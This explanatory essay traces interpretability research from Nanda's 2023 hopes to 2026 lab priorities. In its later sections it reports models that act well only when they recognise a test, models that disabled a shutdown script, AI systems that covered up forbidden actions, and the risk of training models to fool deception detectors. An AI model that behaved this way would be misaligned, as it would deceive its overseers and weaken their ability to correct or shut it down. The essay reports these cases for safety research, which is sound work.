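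In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found much of what Nanda hoped for. The models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line for overall size. The researchers altered these representations and showed that the models use them to add. They proposed that the models combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, as in the modular addition network. But they did not isolate the hard step, multiplying sines and cosines.

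Rotation may also be only part of how language models add. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The second path resembles a lookup table more than a calculation with angles. The toy network was therefore a good guide to how language models represent numbers, but they may not add them the same way.

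### Five features in two dimensions

Nanda named superposition as a core obstacle to interpreting larger models. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. For example, the values of two neurons in a layer are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Two features can be represented at right angles without interfering. Five can fit, with some interference, if the network spaces their directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

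If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, projecting the point onto each of the five directions gives the readings

$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

because $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ and $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each then reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. But if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, two or more coincide in only about one in fifty of the cases in which any is active. For rare features, a network may gain more from the extra storage than it loses through such errors.

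Neither neuron has a single meaning, which makes them harder for researchers to interpret. A neuron aligned with feature 1 also responds at 0.31 to each of the two neighbouring features, and its activation drops when either of the other two features is active. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and nobody knows the features' directions in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes the model's internal values $x$, turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

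$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In a common version, training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, so the autoencoder has to rebuild $x$ accurately while keeping most of the list at zero. In the pentagon example, it would ideally turn two overlapping numbers into five separate ones. Its features often look meaningful, but the training objective rewards sparse reconstruction. Treating those features as the units the model itself uses is a further assumption.

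In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal values. If the autoencoders had found the model's real units, one would expect their features to generalise at least as well as the probe.

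Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) answered such results in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody had thought to label. This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, but it means giving up the stronger hope that they would provide the best units for every purpose.

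### Were the neurons readable all along?

In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misdiagnosed the problem. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in the image model InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

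He blames the model's messy late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix topics expanded in small steps from one topic to related ones. For example, one language model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself".

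Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its parts for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Within the range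 where a neuron fires strongly, activations simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

These are much better results than the field expected of neurons in 2023, but each figure has a limit. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. A model can also lose a whole skill while its average loss rises only slightly. Olsson and colleagues point out that even learning arithmetic would barely show on a loss curve. Readable neurons also wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream. A single MLP layer in small GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons can't all write in independent directions. The Goodfire work is good evidence for starting with neurons, but weaker evidence that overlap no longer matters.

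### Who does the work?

Even if every neuron in a large model were readable, there would be millions to read. Nanda joked in 2023 that needing a day for each neuron in GPT-3 would be a nice problem to have. He expected people to fully reverse-engineer a frontier model only once AI systems could do much of the work. Those systems would have to be more capable than the ones available then, but perhaps still below human level. He said the field was nowhere near this, and that he couldn't yet automate much of his research even with ordinary computer programs.

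By 2026, AI agents do much of the work of interpreting neurons. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, agents run experiments on a neuron and write a description of it, which the researchers then test by prediction and simulation. Text produced from these descriptions can activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the improvement to better tools and more modern models, and reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters.

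The agents mostly describe single neurons and their immediate connections, which isn't enough to explain an algorithm. In the modular addition network, simple formulas describe most of the neurons, but explaining how the network adds also requires the trigonometric identity that connects those formulas.

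## How could interpretability reduce the risk from AI, and how has that hope fared?

In 2023, Nanda expected computer programs to reach human-level intelligence or beyond, and thought it would plausibly be hard to tell why such a program behaves well. It might be aligned, meaning that it really tries to do what its developers want. It might have learned to deceive them or to exploit flaws in its training. Or it might be trying to do the right thing but have learned a slightly wrong version of it. Nanda wanted to examine the computation behind a program's answers because all of these can produce the same answers in a test.

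In the interview, Filan brought up language models that play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Such a system might propose a joint invasion of Germany to another player while planning something else. Nanda replied that the message would look reasonable, so someone who sees only the messages has little evidence of the real plan. But anyone who claims to understand the computation behind the message must be able to explain why the system sent it, including any hidden plan.

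Filan distinguished two ways this could help. Researchers could examine a particular model before its release and decide whether to trust it, or they could build a general science of how networks learn, without knowing in advance which parts of it would matter. Nanda found the first somewhat more compelling. He wasn't sure that a better science of deep learning would reduce the risk at all, and he wouldn't have been surprised if it increased the risk. Still, he thought it was a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science. Alignment researchers talk about models that have goals, make plans or know what situation they are in, and he doubted that anyone knew whether these ideas match what happens inside a network. He thought reverse-engineering a few agents would help to answer that.

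### How good would the tools have to be?

Nanda described success as a sliding scale. At the low end, a large team spends two years searching a single system for signs of misalignment, which he called "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". (A developer would probably have replaced the system before such an audit ended.) A one-day audit that gives a reasonable idea of whether a system is deceptive would be more useful. Automatic checks that alignment researchers could run on their own methods would be better still, since it is hard to judge from a system's actions alone whether a method has worked. At the most ambitious end, developers would build such checks into training, so that each weight update also responds to what the checks find inside the system.

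Researchers might also use interpretability tools to persuade AI labs to take alignment more seriously, if they could show every lab an early system that is clearly deceptive in a way too subtle to notice without the tools.

Nanda was wary of using the tools in training. Training changes the weights in whatever way improves the score. If the score includes a deception detector's reading, training can improve it either by stopping the deception or by making the detector miss it. Nanda called the idea "extremely scary and suspicious", and said no existing tool was robust enough for him to be comfortable with any amount of training against it. Training against a tool, the use at the top of his scale, could therefore undermine the other uses, because the laboratory may no longer be able to rely on that tool in an audit.

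As a fallback, he also suggested that understanding a whole network might be unnecessary. It might be enough to find the circuits for deception, certain dangerous capabilities, internally represented goals and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), which might be much easier.

This assumes that deception has a recognisable form inside a network. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda was unsure whether it does. A model might have one clear internal signal for lying, or deception might emerge from many simple rules of thumb. He also said that a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, might represent deception differently from an ordinary language model. If so, a detector developed on one could fail on the other.

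### Might it speed up AI instead?

Filan asked whether published interpretability research might do more to help developers build stronger AI than to make AI safe. Nanda said this was by far his strongest guess at how his work could do harm. If researchers really understand networks, they should also be able to improve them. He hoped the field would become good enough for audits before it became good enough to matter for building better models, but he found the reverse perfectly plausible.

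Scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power, were a discouraging precedent. Filan thought that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had done much of the early work, and that it had mostly helped the wider world train better models. Nanda agreed that scaling laws had plausibly done more harm than good, but he argued, weakly by his own account, that the analogy was a bad one. Companies learned from scaling laws how large to make their models, how much data to collect and, above all, that making models bigger would keep working. Scaling laws don't help anyone decide whether a given model is aligned. Interpretability examines the details that scaling laws average away, so he expected it to be much less useful for building powerful AI. He admitted that the comparison was hard to make fairly, because he already knew the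 main results of scaling-law research, while those of interpretability were still to come.

One example that made Nanda more worried was a recent paper proposing an architecture to rival the transformer at using distant text. The paper compared its design with induction heads, which seemed to have inspired it, though Nanda didn't know whether the design would matter. He called the paper S4, but this may be a slip, since S4 dates from 2021, before Olsson and colleagues published their work on induction heads. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a December 2022 paper that builds on S4, fits his description better.

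Nanda's rule of thumb was to be very careful about publishing anything closely tied to improving frontier models, such as Google's PaLM at the time. That included studying those models directly to find and fix their faults. He was more relaxed about research on smaller models, particular circuits, better techniques and general insights. The later safety work doesn't fit this rule well, because auditors also examine frontier models directly for faults. They look for deception rather than poor performance, but Nanda didn't make that distinction when he stated the rule in 2023.

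### One safeguard among several

By July 2025, Nanda was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had lowered his hopes for the field. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarized him as warning that its most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium big deal. He didn't want people to conclude that they should scale back the field.

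Part of the problem is that a model does many things at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up the fact, but the word "Jordan" and the fact that basketball is a common sport also make "basketball" more likely. Something else has to make the answer come out in English. A full explanation would have to cover every such influence. Researchers also find a model's concepts only approximately. They might locate the direction that represents refusal with some error, which is good enough for predicting refusals but not for very precise work.

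Checking an explanation can be harder still. If a model makes a false statement, it may be lying, mistaken, or blindly following a rule of thumb, and researchers often have no independent way to find out which. Even a successful experiment can mislead them. Nanda's example was a well-known paper in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the edit had instead added a new fact strong enough to override the old one. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". This matters for safety because a developer may think it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model when the knowledge is still there but overridden.

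These problems weaken the original case for auditing. To be confident that a model isn't deceptive, auditors would have to understand so much of it that no deception could be hidden in the rest. Nanda no longer expected them to achieve that, and in spring 2025 he had published the article "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He told 80,000 Hours that no other method could guarantee this either, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. He thought that a moderately reliable detector would still be very valuable as one of several safeguards. That is a good reason not to call the field useless, but such a detector would lack much of the rigour and reliability that attracted him in 2023.

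He now praised linear probes most, a tool much older than mechanistic interpretability. While comparing probes with sparse autoencoders, his team had tested the probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with harmful requests. The models often complied, but their internal values still contained the information that the request was harmful. The jailbreak had stopped that information from triggering a refusal, but a probe could still detect it earlier in the model. Wiblin cited a detection rate of 99.9%. Nanda said the figure was technically true but less impressive than it sounded, because the probes detected harmful requests from users rather than harmful intentions in the model, and attackers had not yet had much opportunity to try to defeat them. The great advantage of probes is that they are cheap enough to use on every request, whereas a more expensive monitor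 might double the cost of running a model such as Google's Gemini.

### What has looking inside found?

Nanda was especially impressed by an experiment that Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal and gave it to several teams of researchers, only some of which could use a sparse autoencoder. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most of the teams eventually found the goal, and that a team with the autoencoder won. Its one member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started, so the others formed a separate team, which did less well. The tool probably helped, but with so few teams, one person's skill could explain much of the margin. The teams also knew that they were looking for a hidden goal, which auditors of a real model would not.

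Anthropic later used evidence from the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it was about to release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the case and announced a change of direction at Google DeepMind. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

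Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic countered this by steering. They had a direction $v$ in the model's internal space that represented awareness of being in a test, and they subtracted it while the model ran. In the notation used earlier for the residual stream, this kind of steering amounts to

$$x_i' = x_i - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This is close to the situation Nanda had described in 2023, because the test results alone could not distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well in tests.

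The rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%, because steering removed only part of the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because steering altered the model and may have caused some of the bad behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but it doesn't show how often the unaltered model would misbehave in ordinary use.

A smaller experiment examined wrong answers that might look like ignorance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used 129 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly. When the prompt signalled harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the errors to internal features, and accuracy recovered to 93% when they intervened. They present the result as preliminary, and it concerns a form of refusal rather than misalignment. But it shows that internal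 evidence can explain a failure that would be hard to diagnose from the answers alone.

In another case, researchers didn't need to look inside the models. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had given models ten easy maths problems and warned them after the third that they would be shut down after the next one. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, which AI safety researchers had worried about for decades.

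Senthooran Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, first read a model's chain of thought. The model had reasoned that its task was to solve ten problems and that a shutdown would prevent this, or that the shutdown script might be the real puzzle. He then varied the prompt to test whether this reasoning explained the model's resistance to shutdown. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, or that another model would take over the task, the resistance fell to zero. Even when told that it would be deleted afterwards and replaced by a better model, it finished its task without interfering. Nanda concluded that the model had been confused about its instructions. He still considered such behaviour a real risk, but more a risk of accidents than of misalignment.

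### Two laboratories change course

Drawing on cases like these, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Their reasons were that rapid AI progress had created new opportunities, and that partial understanding had already proved useful while anything close to complete reverse-engineering remained far out of reach.

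They were also unhappy with how they had spent 2024, much of which went into sparse autoencoders. They had found designs that rebuilt a model's internal values more accurately for a given number of active features. But they couldn't say what this improvement meant, or how much improvement would make an autoencoder useful. They learned far more from testing autoencoders on practical tasks, which gave the disappointing results described earlier.

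Their remedy is the proxy task, an objective task with a measurable result. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to their larger goal. If the problem is that models recognise tests, the task might be to suppress that recognition as far as possible. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when these fail. It still supports exploration driven by curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the findings. The team concedes that this approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this pragmatic style.

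The most probing criticism came from people who wanted the field to stay ambitious. One commenter on the post argued that planning around impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The commenter also thought that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve misalignment, and that pragmatic interpretability was another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most. Others replied that most progress comes from partial improvements, and that large reductions in risk are possible without a deep theory of intelligence. Another commenter responded to the point about discovery by suggesting that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created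 the danger, which is close to Nanda's own worry from 2023.

A separate reply, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take more effort but compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it improves understanding. The essay's example is a kind of tool that turns a model's internal values into written explanations. Nobody can trace which part of the values led to a given explanation, and the tool may describe thinking that never happened.

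This is a real danger, since a strict version of the new rule might have ruled out the analysis of modular addition, which didn't beat any rival method at a practical task. But the team's work on autoencoders shows the opposite danger, because they spent months improving a score without learning much about their original question. Their rule does leave room for exploration, and they say they aren't claiming that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. How much of that work survives will depend on how generously laboratories apply the time limits.

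A long-standing sceptic, who had left interpretability out of the 2021 survey *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The sceptic blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. The change only partly vindicates that view, because the team's leading example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, is a success for interpretability.

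A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

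One reason is that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

The other main reason is that reading what models write may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2025, Nanda had guessed that reading the chain of thought would stay valuable for another one to three years.

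The two teams have partly different reasons for similar changes. Google DeepMind's team dropped complete understanding as its main goal because it seemed out of reach and simpler methods often worked. Anthropic's team worries that one of the most useful of those methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. If a future model resisted shutdown without writing down why, Rajamanoharan could still vary its instructions, but he would have no written reasoning to help him choose which changes to try. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's internal values directly.
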